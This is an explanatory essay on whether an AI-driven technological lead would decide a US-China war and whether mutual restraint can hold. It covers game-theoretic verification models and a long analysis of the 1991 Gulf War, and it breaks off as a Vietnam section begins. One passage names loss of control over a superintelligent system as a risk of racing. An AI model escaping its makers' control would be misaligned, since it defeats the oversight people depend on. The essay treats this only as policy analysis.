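# The military AI arms race: whether a twenty-year technological lead decides wars, and whether restraint can work when rivals keep going

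## The argument for racing and the terms it uses

Military AI is AI that armed forces use for intelligence, targeting, planning, cyber operations or the control of weapons. Many countries are working on it, including the United States and China. For about a decade, officials, company heads and researchers have argued over whether either of those two could safely slow down while the other continued. The dispute covers both weapons that armies could field soon and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

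On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking companies to slow the rate at which their models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed a more controlled pace. President Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that two weeks later, at the end of a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the country led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put the lead at two years. The longer quotation in Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) shows that he was answering people in the United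 States who wanted a slowdown, and that he compared their fears to hoaxes.

Trump was speaking of AI in general, which he prefers to call "super intelligence", whatever its level of ability. Getting from a year's lead in AI to the outcome of a war takes several more steps, and advocates of racing have supplied them. In order, they are:

1. A lead of twenty to thirty years in military technology is decisive.
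2. AI can turn a lead of a year or two into a lead of that size.
3. The rival will not stop.
4. An agreement to stop would fail, because breakout (leaving or breaking a limit fast enough to gain an advantage before the other side can respond) is too easy.
5. So the side that slows first loses.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Without premise 2, a country that pauses for a year falls only a year behind, and armies have often survived a gap of that size. Without premise 4, the two countries could slow down together and neither would fall behind.

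### Who made the argument, and how much they claimed

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo combined the first two premises in 2020. He listed technologies he thought would matter in a conventional war around 2040. The most important were better command, intelligence and cyber capabilities, followed by self-aiming rifles, drone swarms, cheap access to space and 3D printing of parts. He thought AI that was good at engineering, but not godlike, could produce all of it quickly, and that a faction twenty years ahead of everyone else would have an enormous advantage, perhaps enough for a small group to conquer the world. He said he had no military expertise and guessed that an expert would strike out about a third of the list. He also thought war was an unlikely route to an AI takeover, and gave far more weight to persuasion and politics.

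In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, used the same comparison to make a case for American policy. His example was the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition beat Iraq's army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He wrote that the war illustrated how "a 20-30 year lead in military technology can be decisive". He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would make a century of ordinary progress in weapons in less than ten years, and robot factories would then mass-produce the results. If AI improved fast enough at the critical stage, he thought a lead of a few months might be enough.

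Shorter versions of the argument tend to omit Aschenbrenner's qualifications. He thought the United States could fall behind in one or two ordinary technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, and make up for it elsewhere, so his claim does not extend to a somewhat better targeting system. He granted that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down. He also wanted the leader to be able to slow down. He argued that a lead of about two years would let the United States "cash in" part of it on safety, perhaps by waiting six months at a dangerous moment, and offer China a deal once the outcome was clear. He thought slowing first would be ruinous in a close race, and he valued a comfortable lead largely because it would allow a pause.

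Premise 2 rests on a calculation of capability lag, which is how far one military's fielded technology is behind another's, measured in years of development at the ordinary pace. Suppose AI multiplies that pace by *m*, and the rival follows the same path *L* calendar years later. Once the faster pace has lasted *L* years, the lag is *m* × *L*. A century of progress in a decade means *m* = 10, so a two-year lead becomes a twenty-year lag, the bottom of the range in premise 1. For Trump's year and a half to become twenty years, *m* would have to be more than 13. With *m* = 2, which would already be a remarkable acceleration, a year and a half would become three years.

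So a great deal depends on *m*, which has to describe weapons that troops already have, not designs still waiting for factories, tests and training. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that the improvement must come in a very rapid leap. If it came gradually, other states would build their own systems and keep rough parity, and they would see the danger early enough to interfere.

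Premise 3 has official backing in Washington. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said in September 2026 that China had "already rejected" slowing down, as Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports. Some evidence supports him. According to Chan's *China is scared of AI* (2026), Chinese companies are short of computing power and think AI is a long way from rapidly improving itself. They see no imminent crisis to slow down for, and they want to close the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that the United States sent technical experts to the only official dialogue on AI safety held under President Biden, in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

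The Associated Press quotes a post, written before the summit by a social media account linked to Chinese state media, saying that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies. This refusal to go first may be a pretext. But if it is sincere, premise 3 is too strong and should be narrowed to the claim that the rival will not stop while it expects the other side to continue.

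### Three meanings of "decisive"

A technological lead can be decisive for a battle, a campaign or the political aim of a war. It is decisive for a battle when it determines which side destroys the other in a single engagement. A campaign is a connected series of operations, such as an invasion or an air offensive. The political aim is what the attacker went to war to obtain, such as a new government, a different border or lasting security. An army may win every battle and still not achieve that aim.

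Aschenbrenner's example and his conclusion involve different kinds of decisive advantage. In Iraq, a technological lead decided a 100-hour campaign. For superintelligence he predicts "complete dominance", which would mean that the loser could no longer refuse the winner's political demands. Dominating China or Russia in this way would require overcoming their nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage the warheads, and factories might produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. The Gulf War is not evidence for any of these forecasts. Katzke and Futerman accordingly list the defeat of nuclear deterrence as a separate condition. Unless it is met, the first state to build superintelligence would not gain a decisive military advantage.

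### The security dilemma and two games

Even governments with no wish to attack anyone may end up racing. Steps that one state takes for its own safety can make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and Robert Jervis gave a widely used definition of it in 1978. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) illustrates the dilemma for military AI with a question Robert Work raised as US deputy secretary of defense. He asked how the United States should respond if its competitors hand decisions to machines that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. Automating too would restore the balance, but commanders on both sides would then have less control over their forces.

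Charles Glaser, whose work Scharre draws on, argues that making a rival less secure may strengthen deterrence, and that arming is sometimes the right choice even when the rival is sure to arm in reply. The harm comes from the responses and from haste. Schedule pressure led the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash and killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Scharre worries that fear of a rival would cut testing short in the same way for AI systems, which are harder to test than aircraft.

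Whether two states in a security dilemma can both hold back depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. Game theory offers two simple models. In each, both sides choose at the same time to restrain themselves or to race, and the table gives the payoff to "us" first and to the rival second. Here is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
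| We race | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival shows restraint, a side earns 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If the rival races, it earns 2 by racing and 1 by restraint. Racing earns 1 more in either case, so better information about what the rival is likely to do would not change the choice. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get from mutual restraint.

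A stag hunt, which many writers call a trust dilemma, differs in one respect: each side likes mutual restraint better than racing ahead alone.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| We race | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Restraint is now worth 1 + 3*p* and racing 2 + *p*, so restraint is at least as good as racing if *p* is at least one half. The two stable outcomes are both sides restraining and both sides racing, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Inspections, public commitments and a record of keeping promises are therefore useful here, unlike in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

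Advocates of racing usually reason as if the prisoner's dilemma were the right model. Even if it is, racing may not be the best choice, because states face the dilemma repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier choices.

### When cheating stays hidden

Suppose the two sides play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. They agree to restrain themselves, and each promises to race permanently if it catches the other cheating. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with the present one. A patient government that expects to stay in power has a *d* near 1. Suppose cheating stays hidden for *n* rounds.

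A government that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in all. One that cheats gets 4 for *n* rounds, while the other side still restrains itself, and 2 in every round after that. Its total is

[4(1 − *dⁿ*) + 2*dⁿ*] / (1 − *d*).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when 3 ≥ 4 − 2*dⁿ*, or *dⁿ* ≥ 1/2. If the other side notices a violation after one round, *d* must be at least 0.50. If it takes two rounds, *d* must be at least 0.71, and if it takes five, 0.87. The faster each side detects violations, the less patient governments need to be to keep an agreement, and slow detection can break one that both sides would like to keep.

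All this assumes that the victim can still punish the cheat once it finds out, which a decisive lead would prevent. If the hidden rounds are enough to make the cheat unbeatable, it collects 4 in every later round too, and no value of *d* below 1 makes honesty the better choice. If the cheat instead has a chance *w* of securing a decisive lead before anyone notices, the condition for honesty becomes (1 − *w*)*dⁿ* ≥ 1/2. With *w* at one quarter and two hidden rounds, *d* must be at least 0.82. If *w* is above one half, no value of *d* below 1 meets the condition.

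This is how premise 1 supports premise 4. Aschenbrenner makes the same point by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. He writes that the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme would not have let either one overpower the other. A small violation can overturn the balance when the limits are very low or the technology is moving fast. He counts AI as a fast-moving technology and concludes that any arms control would be "extremely unstable", at least in the early phase around superintelligence. Premise 2 adds to the instability, because faster progress leaves fewer months between the start of cheating and the decisive lead.

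An agreement can survive only if the other side can detect a violation and respond before the violator's lead becomes decisive. It could respond with sabotage instead of a matching programme. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that states could deter a bid for superintelligence by threatening to disable the AI infrastructure behind it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Punishment would then come early enough to work, but it would also mean one nuclear power attacking another's data centres.

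### Is superintelligence a stag hunt?

Katzke and Futerman cite the danger of such attacks in their reply to the case for racing. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. From these premises, they argue that a race threatens the survival of the state that wins it.

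A rival that believes in the decisive advantage has good reason to strike before the project is complete. The leader avoids this danger only if the rival does not understand what is at stake (in which case there is no race to win), if the project stays secret (which is hard when it needs so much hardware and electricity), or if the rival thinks it can win, which means a close race with no time for safety. A system able to defeat every army would also be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped their control, and the very fast progress that a decisive advantage requires would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even a controllable system would give whoever directed it overwhelming power at home, including the means for a coup. Because winning is so dangerous, governments should prefer mutual restraint to racing ahead alone. That preference makes the game a stag hunt, and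 Katzke and Futerman infer that verification, by which each side checks that the other is complying, could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

How confident a state must be that its rival will show restraint before doing so itself depends on the payoffs. The paper's example assigns 10 to mutual restraint, 1 to mutual racing, 2 to a lone racer and 0 to a lone restrainer. (Its table swaps the last two values, which doesn't fit the game described in the text.) With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival restrains itself is above only one-ninth. But the assumption that makes racing dangerous also makes it terrible to be left behind. If the lone restrainer's payoff is −7 instead of 0, the required chance rises to one half.

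In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America holds back, with both outcomes equally bad. Katzke and Futerman say the United States will build. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure of Chinese restraint. If the risk of losing control were 50 percent, even odds would be enough. How reliable a treaty's verification must be therefore depends on how dangerous governments believe the technology is, and they disagree about that. Trump treats the catastrophic risks as a hoax. Chinese policymakers, in Chan's account, worry more about political and social risks than about machines beyond human control. A government that sees little danger in winning is playing a prisoner's dilemma whatever its rival thinks, and a rival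 that knows this will race as well. The stag hunt would describe the two governments' situation if both came to share Katzke and Futerman's view of the risks, but it describes their situation in September 2026 less well.

Katzke and Futerman's practical claim is also limited to superintelligence. They build on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspection thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes military secrets as well. AI in general is a hard case because civilian and military systems look much alike and are spread through the whole economy, and Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for all of it is unlikely to succeed. A superintelligence project would be easier to identify, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They add that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites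 or to do it with much less hardware. So their argument does little to refute premise 4 for targeting software, drones and cyber weapons.

The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the shrinking American lead. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that cooperation had become the rational American response. The Council on Foreign Relations piece argues instead that the smaller gap makes it easier for China to put the United States at risk. Part of the disagreement is over whether the United States can still have a lead large enough to rely on.

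### The nuclear analogy and the words "arms race"

Most of these ideas come from the study of nuclear weapons and rest on assumptions about how AI resembles them. The argument for racing depends mainly on the assumption that a single development in AI would suddenly shift the balance of power, as with the atomic bomb. Proposals for control rely on a different similarity, that both technologies require a scarce input governments can count and restrict, such as fissile material for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case and collected the objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and nobody knows how fast it will develop. Hatz still thinks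 the comparison is useful, partly because researchers can also learn from nuclear policies that would not work for AI. One of the works reviewed, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping other countries from acquiring the weapons. The major powers have not yet reached such an understanding about AI.

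The term "arms race" is contested for similar reasons. It means a rapid build-up of weapons by rivals, each in response to the other. Scharre argues that competition in AI doesn't qualify, because AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. He also applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who counted a rivalry as an arms race only if military spending on both sides grew by more than 10 percent a year, when 4 to 5 percent was normal. By one estimate, the United States spent $5 billion on defence research on AI in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its military budget, so doubling that amount would barely change total military spending.

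The figures are six years old, and the test is strict. A country could multiply its stock of autonomous weapons (those that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) and stay well under Wallace's threshold. Hatz reports that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, but accept that the wider technology race could contain an arms race in military applications. Different countries can lead the two races. The lead Trump described was in the wider race, and such a lead creates a capability lag only once armed forces have fielded the results.

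## The Gulf War of 1991

Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War as a case where a technological lead of 20 to 30 years was decisive. The war began on 2 August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait. According to Jamieson (2015), in *The Victor*, an official US Air Force history, the United States and thirty-eight other countries formed a coalition against Iraq. The coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991. Its aircraft quickly crippled Iraq's air defences and parts of its command network, then attacked the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait for more than a month, almost unopposed. The ground attack started on 24 February, and four days later the Iraqi army was out of Kuwait.

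Two US Marine divisions attacked straight into Kuwait, through the Iraqi defences near the coast. The main attack came far to the west, where two army corps drove north into the Iraqi desert and one of them, VII Corps, turned east towards the Republican Guard, Iraq's best-equipped troops. Most of the conscripts at the border surrendered. VII Corps took about 41 hours to destroy the parts of the Guard and some regular armoured divisions that stood in its path. It destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and 1,224 armoured troop carriers. It lost at most 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, and 47 soldiers.

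### The losses and the forecasts

The fullest analysis of why the coalition lost so few people is *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996). Biddle, then a defence analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, counts 240 dead among 795,000 coalition troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. That rate is less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland and France in 1939 and 1940.

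Aschenbrenner and The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* both give 292 dead, while Biddle gives 240 for the whole coalition. The two totals seem to count different people. Official American figures show about 147 deaths in battle and 145 from accidents and other causes, so 292 is probably the American total from all causes. Biddle's 240 includes 148 Americans, which matches the battle deaths alone. Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, lists 146 American and 63 other battle deaths, and finds that Iraqi defenders directly killed at most 54 of the Americans. The rest died from friendly fire, unexploded munitions and a missile that hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia.

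Of the published predictions of coalition casualties that Biddle collected, the best was too high by a factor of three, the next best by a factor of six, and most by more than ten. Some official projections were reportedly too high by a factor of more than 200. The forecasters knew about the coalition's weapons, so their errors did not come from overlooking its technological lead.

### How far behind was Iraq?

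Comparing the years when the two sides' weapons first entered service in any country gives a rough measure of the capability lag. Where Iraq had no equivalent of an American weapon, the lag in 1991 was at least as long as the weapon had been in American service.

| | Coalition | Iraq | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tank | M1A1 (1985) | T-72 (1973) | 12 |
| Best tank against an older Iraqi one | M1A1 (1985) | T-55 (1958) | 27 |
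| Marines' main tank against Iraq's best | M60A1 (1962) | T-72 (1973) | −11 |
| Thermal sights on tanks | about 1980 | none | at least 11 |
| Laser-guided bombs | 1968 | none in use | at least 23 |
| Stealth aircraft | F-117 (1983) | none | at least 8 |
| Satellite navigation | first satellite 1978, handheld sets issued in haste 1990–91 | none | 1 to 13 |

A lead of 20 to 30 years fits the guided bombs and the older Iraqi tanks. It is too long for the T-72, though Iraq's were export models with poorer armour and ammunition than the Soviet army's. The Marines' M60A1 was an older design than the Republican Guard's tanks.

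Dates of first use can also mislead. Laser-guided bombs appeared during the Vietnam War, and Malkasian attributes the change in 1991 partly to the United States having bought more of them since then. Some of Iraq's lag came from not buying technology that was already available. Mueller points out that truckers and boaters were already using satellite navigation, but Iraq never bothered to buy receivers, even though it was spending heavily on missiles and nuclear weapons.

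Another measure of the lead is how long other countries took to catch up. Thirty years after the war, Air & Space Forces Magazine judged that America's main rivals had copied its stealth, guided weapons and satellite intelligence. By that measure, the lead was about as long as Aschenbrenner claims, but it was a lead over the Soviet Union and China, which did not fight in 1991. Against Iraq, "20 to 30 years" fairly describes part of the arsenal but exaggerates the lead in tanks, which did the heaviest fighting.

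### The explanation from technology

Most accounts written soon after the war credited the victory to the coalition's technology. In one version, stealth, precise bombs and the suppression of air defences let aircraft destroy the Iraqi army's equipment, or its will to fight, before ground troops arrived. In another, the M1A1 tank won the ground battles. Its thermal sight, which forms an image from heat, let the crew see through darkness and dust. Its 120 mm gun fired dense depleted-uranium rounds at targets well beyond the range of Iraqi guns, and its armour stopped most of the Iraqi rounds that hit it.

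Biddle tested both versions by checking what each implied. If bombing explains the low losses, few Iraqi weapons can have survived it, but about 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles did. The average unit had lost 48 percent of its tanks, but the Republican Guard had lost less than 24 percent. Many surviving crews gave up, so Biddle also used the five divisions known to have resisted VII Corps to estimate that at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles fought back. In 1967, some 2,250 Arab tanks had destroyed about 300 Israeli ones. At the same rate, these 1,200 vehicles would have destroyed 160 coalition vehicles, but the actual number was about 40.

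The Marines' experience is good evidence that the M1A1 doesn't fully explain the low losses. They fought mainly in M60A1s, most of which lacked thermal sights, 120 mm guns, depleted-uranium rounds and modern composite armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army, both in number and as a share of those they had. But the comparison isn't clean. The Marines didn't face the Republican Guard, which was in southern Iraq, although regular armoured divisions on their front did fight back. They also had the same command of the air as the rest of the coalition. They later estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on their front had been empty, in many cases because the crews were sheltering from aircraft.

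The last test comes from the National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, where US Army units fight mock battles against a resident force that imitates a Soviet-equipped enemy. In hundreds of these battles, simulated T-72s had almost always beaten units with M1A1s. The resident force has the advantage of fighting on the same ground all year, and neither side uses live ammunition. Still, if the M1A1 guaranteed one-sided victories, they should have been most common here.

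### The Battle of 73 Easting

One battle shows how the technological lead and Iraqi mistakes worked together. On the afternoon of 26 February, the 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was scouting ahead of VII Corps in a sandstorm. Three of its troops (units of 20 to 30 armoured vehicles) ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard's Tawakalna Division near a north-south map line called 73 Easting. *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle, 1992) reports that crews could see 400 to 600 metres through ordinary sights, and sometimes only 100, but 1,500 metres or more through thermal sights.

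Captain H. R. McMaster, later a US national security adviser, commanded the troop that hit the main position first. In about 40 minutes, its 9 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles knocked out 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles. By the end of the battle, the three troops had destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one of its crew, and American fire probably destroyed a second Bradley. The Americans were attacking a prepared position held by a larger force. They hit with 85 percent of their shots, which was better than their peacetime standard.

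Biddle lists the mistakes that made this possible. Western crews dig their tanks into the ground and hide the soil, but the Guard had piled sand around its vehicles on the surface. The sand would not stop a tank round, and the heaps gave away the vehicles' positions because they were the only features on a flat plain. The Guard had no mines or ditches to slow an attacker and almost no artillery support. Worst of all, the outposts in front gave no alarm, though a single word by radio would have been enough, and the commander behind them didn't take their silence as a warning.

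Weeks of bombing made the lack of warning far more damaging. Air strikes had destroyed few of these Iraqi crews' tanks, but the crews had learned that aircraft targeted tanks, so they kept few men inside. When the first shells landed, many soldiers thought it was an air raid and took shelter. In one troop's sector, 18 minutes passed before anyone shot back.

### Fighting the battle again on a computer

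Soon after the war, researchers surveyed the battlefield, interviewed the participants and reconstructed the movements of each vehicle. Analysts could then rerun the battle in Janus, an Army combat simulation that represents every tank and gun separately, and change one factor at a time.

Christenson and Zirkle did this first, and their results favour the technological explanation. Their basic version produced losses close to the real ones. When they gave the Iraqis thermal sights too, the Iraqis destroyed nearly two American vehicles for each one they lost. When they also turned the Iraqi vehicles to face the attack, the Americans lost about 65 of their 67 vehicles. Losses were nearly equal in clear weather, when ordinary sights had almost the same range as thermal ones. They concluded that better sensors were a major cause of the American success. However, each result was an average of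 only three runs, and in clear weather the real commanders would have had aircraft and helicopters.

Biddle used simulations of the same battle to ask what would have happened if the Iraqis had made fewer mistakes. He varied two Iraqi errors (poor positions and lack of warning) and two American technologies (thermal sights and the control of the air that kept Iraqi crews out of their vehicles). He also varied whether the Americans arrived strung out over 30 kilometres, an error they had avoided in the real battle. The simulated American force had about 68 armoured vehicles.

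| Run | Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | Thermal sights | Command of the air | American formation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | poor | none | yes | yes | concentrated | 2 |
| A | good | given | yes | yes | concentrated | almost 50 |
| B | good | none | yes | yes | concentrated | 5 |
| C | poor | given | yes | yes | concentrated | about 2 |
| D | poor | given | no | yes | concentrated | 39 |
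| E | poor | none | no | yes | concentrated | 16 |
| F | poor | none | no | no | concentrated | 40 |
| G | poor | none | yes | yes | strung out | more than 25 |

In run A the Americans keep every technological advantage but lose more than 70 percent of their vehicles, while Iraqi losses fall from 86 to about 30. Each Iraqi tank now waits at the bottom of a dug ramp, with only its commander's head above ground, and drives up to fire when he sees a target. The Americans' thermal sights have a range of well over a kilometre in the storm, but their crews can't see the hidden tanks until they are close enough for the Iraqis to see them too. Because of the warning, the Iraqi crews are also back in their vehicles before the shooting starts.

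In runs B and C, correcting only one error hardly helps the Iraqis, because a tank on the surface is visible from far off even if its crew is ready, and a well-dug-in tank is harmless if its crew is in a bunker. But removing the American technology raises American losses just as much as removing the Iraqi mistakes. Against an Iraqi force that makes both errors, American losses rise from 2 to 40 when the Americans lack thermal sights and command of the air.

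The value of a technology also depends on which mistakes the enemy makes. Thermal sights save the Americans 14 vehicles when the Iraqis make both errors (the base run against run E), but about 37 when the Iraqis get a warning and still sit on the surface (run C against run D). Adding up separate contributions from technology and skill would miss this interaction.

Biddle attributes the coalition's low losses to "a synergistic interaction between a major skill imbalance and new technology". Skilled Americans were able to exploit Iraqi mistakes, and advanced weapons made those mistakes far more damaging. Neither the technological lead nor the skill gap alone explains the result. Earlier wars between good and bad armies had not produced such low losses, and Biddle thinks coalition casualties would probably have reached or exceeded the forecasts without Iraqi mistakes. He suggests, more tentatively,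 that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but makes much less difference between equally skilled ones.

The simulation supports this less firmly than the table might suggest. Janus gives every crew American standards of gunnery and coordination unless the analyst changes that setting, so run A models an army of American quality in Soviet tanks. Iraq would have needed much more than better-dug tank positions and a working warning system to field such an army. The US Army's own runs, with tanks dug in less deeply, produced results closer to runs B and C. The simulated Americans also follow their historical routes however many vehicles they lose, whereas a real regiment losing most of its vehicles would presumably have stopped and called for help.

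### The critics and Biddle's reply

Four analysts disputed the thesis in 1997, and Biddle (1997) answered them point by point in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. Daryl Press argued that the coalition had more advantages than it needed, and that either better technology or better skill would have been enough on its own. He cited the Burqan oil field as evidence for skill, because Marines without advanced tanks beat off an Iraqi attack there without loss. His evidence for technology was Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi T-72s fired from very close range and still lost badly to M1A1s.

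Biddle replied that defenders have often repelled clumsy attacks with few losses, but that attacking prepared positions with so few losses was new in 1991. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored only between 4 and 11 hits at point-blank range. Their shooting was terrible, so the battle can't show what technology does to a skilled enemy. Four M1A1s were also lost there to shots through their thinner side and rear armour.

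Biddle also objected that Press had changed the question from why the coalition lost so few people to why the war was one-sided. He is right about his own article, but Press's question matters at least as much to the argument about racing, because a technological lead can decide a campaign even if the winner loses thousands of people. Biddle wrote that the surprise "was not that the Coalition would win". His analysis shows that technology alone did not keep the coalition's losses so low, but it leaves open whether technology alone could have won the war with heavier losses.

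The war can't settle that, because no skilled Iraqi force took part. The only evidence of how the same technological lead would fare against a skilled army comes from the mock battles in the Mojave and the simulations.

The other critics gave more credit to air power. Thomas Keaney thought the bombing had left only isolated pockets of resistance and that 73 Easting was unusual. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts argued that the coalition knew much more about what was happening, and that Biddle had built a theory on one simulated battle. Biddle answered that the simulations filled about eight of his forty pages, and that the rest of the Iraqi blocking force, some 1,200 armoured vehicles on a front of more than 80 kilometres, had met the same fate as the brigade at 73 Easting. The Iraqis had moved that force into position after the ground attack began, when bombing had supposedly paralysed them.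 Bombing also couldn't explain why they didn't know how to dig in a tank, since they had fought about as badly against Iran in the 1980s with no serious threat from the air.

This seems right about the origin of the Iraqi mistakes. During the battles, the effects of bombing are harder to separate from those of incompetence, and by Biddle's own account of the empty tanks, aircraft played an important part in the result.

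In the reply, Biddle suspected that the result would have been similar if the Iraqis had owned American equipment and used it as badly as they used their own. But he denied that a large technological gap was ever harmless, writing that an Iraqi army with the weapons of 2091 would not have suffered the same fate against the Americans of 1991. His thesis therefore casts doubt on whether a lead of a decade or two, which the coalition had in most things, would decide a war against a competent opponent. It gives little reason to doubt the advantage from the century of progress that Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence.

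### An army that barely fought

Mueller, a political scientist, thinks both technology and tactics get too much credit. In his view, the Iraqi army was badly led, had no wish to fight for Kuwait, and had mostly lost its morale before the first bomb fell. The Pentagon estimated that Iraq had about 545,000 men in the area when the bombing began, but Mueller thinks there may have been fewer than 200,000, because units were under strength and many soldiers who had gone home on leave never came back.

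He also thinks only a few thousand Iraqi soldiers died, while The Diplomat puts the number at 25,000 to 50,000. American troops buried 577 Iraqi dead. Of the 63,948 prisoners and displaced civilians in American custody, five died of combat wounds, and few of the others were wounded. If tens of thousands had been killed, there should have been at least as many wounded. The bombing was frightening, but soldiers could survive most of it by leaving their tanks and digging holes for shelter.

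Iraq's leaders made matters worse by leaving their western flank open, although newspapers and television had discussed an attack there for months and *Newsweek* had printed a map of almost exactly the American plan. They also put their troops in the desert, where they were outnumbered and outranged, instead of in Kuwait City. A few thousand determined men in the city might have forced the coalition to choose between a bloody street battle and destroying the place it had come to free.

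Mueller's account is convincing for most of the conscripts at the border, but less so for the troops who met VII Corps. At 73 Easting, as Biddle describes it, Iraqi soldiers stayed at their guns as American tanks passed within a few hundred metres, and after dark they counterattacked in several waves. Their vehicles had moved into position two days earlier, so they must have had crews. Hardly anyone surrendered until the armour was gone. Bourque, in *Correcting Myths About the Persian Gulf War*, likewise calls it a myth that bombing had essentially destroyed the Iraqi army before the ground war.

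The two accounts therefore describe different parts of the same army. Neither makes it much easier to infer the effect of a technological lead from the casualty figures. Where Mueller is right, the figures mostly reflect Iraqi unwillingness to fight, and where Biddle is right, they reflect how Iraqi incompetence multiplied the effect of the coalition's technology. The coalition also outnumbered the Iraqis overall, though not in several of the key battles, and had five months to build up its forces in safety. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the United States can no longer count on having that time.

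### Would an AI lead also be a lead in skill?

The Diplomat applies Biddle's thesis to AI and concludes that soldiers' skills will matter more as armies adopt AI and autonomous weapons, so some technological races may not be worth pursuing if they mean less training. In Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), a US Army publication, the editors similarly warn that "technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability".

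But this conclusion may hold less well for AI than for thermal sights, because software may come to do much of the noticing, reporting and coordinating that the Iraqis did badly. A country far ahead in AI might then gain both halves of Biddle's combination, better weapons and better use of them. The same software could also help the weaker side. A defender with ordinary AI might get its alarms through and its artillery on target, avoiding the mistakes that made the lead valuable in 1991. Runs B and C suggest that it would have to correct nearly all of its mistakes before this helped much. The Gulf War doesn't show which effect would be larger.

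### Kuwait freed, Saddam Hussein still in power

The coalition achieved its declared aim of getting Iraq out of Kuwait and restoring the Kuwaiti government. In this sense the victory was decisive for the battles, the campaign and the political aim. But the aim was limited, and it suited the coalition's weapons because an army in the desert can be destroyed or driven out, and the people of Kuwait did not have to be persuaded to accept the result.

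Many officials had also expected the defeat to bring down Saddam Hussein, but it did not. By one estimate, about half of the Republican Guard escaped. Kurds in the north and Shiites in the south rose against him after the war, and his remaining forces crushed both revolts while the coalition stood aside. Two of Mueller's sources independently put the number killed in the revolts at about 35,000, many times his figure for Iraqi soldiers killed in the war, and some two million people lost their homes. Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years, until the United States invaded in 2003.

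## Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iran: wars fought with a large technological lead

The United States had more ambitious aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iran than in Kuwait in 1991. It wanted either a friendly government that would last or a change in a hostile government's behaviour. It had a technological lead in all three wars, and its lead in Afghanistan was larger than in Kuwait.

### Vietnam

American combat troops fought in Vietnam from March 1965 to January 1973 to keep South Vietnam independent and non-communist. Their enemies were southern guerrillas and the regular army of North Vietnam. The capability lag varied by enemy force and by weapon. The guerrillas had no aircraft, tanks or heavy artillery, which put them decades behind. But North Vietnam had modern Soviet fighters, radars and anti-aircraft missiles, and its soldiers' Kalashnikov rifles were about as good as American ones.

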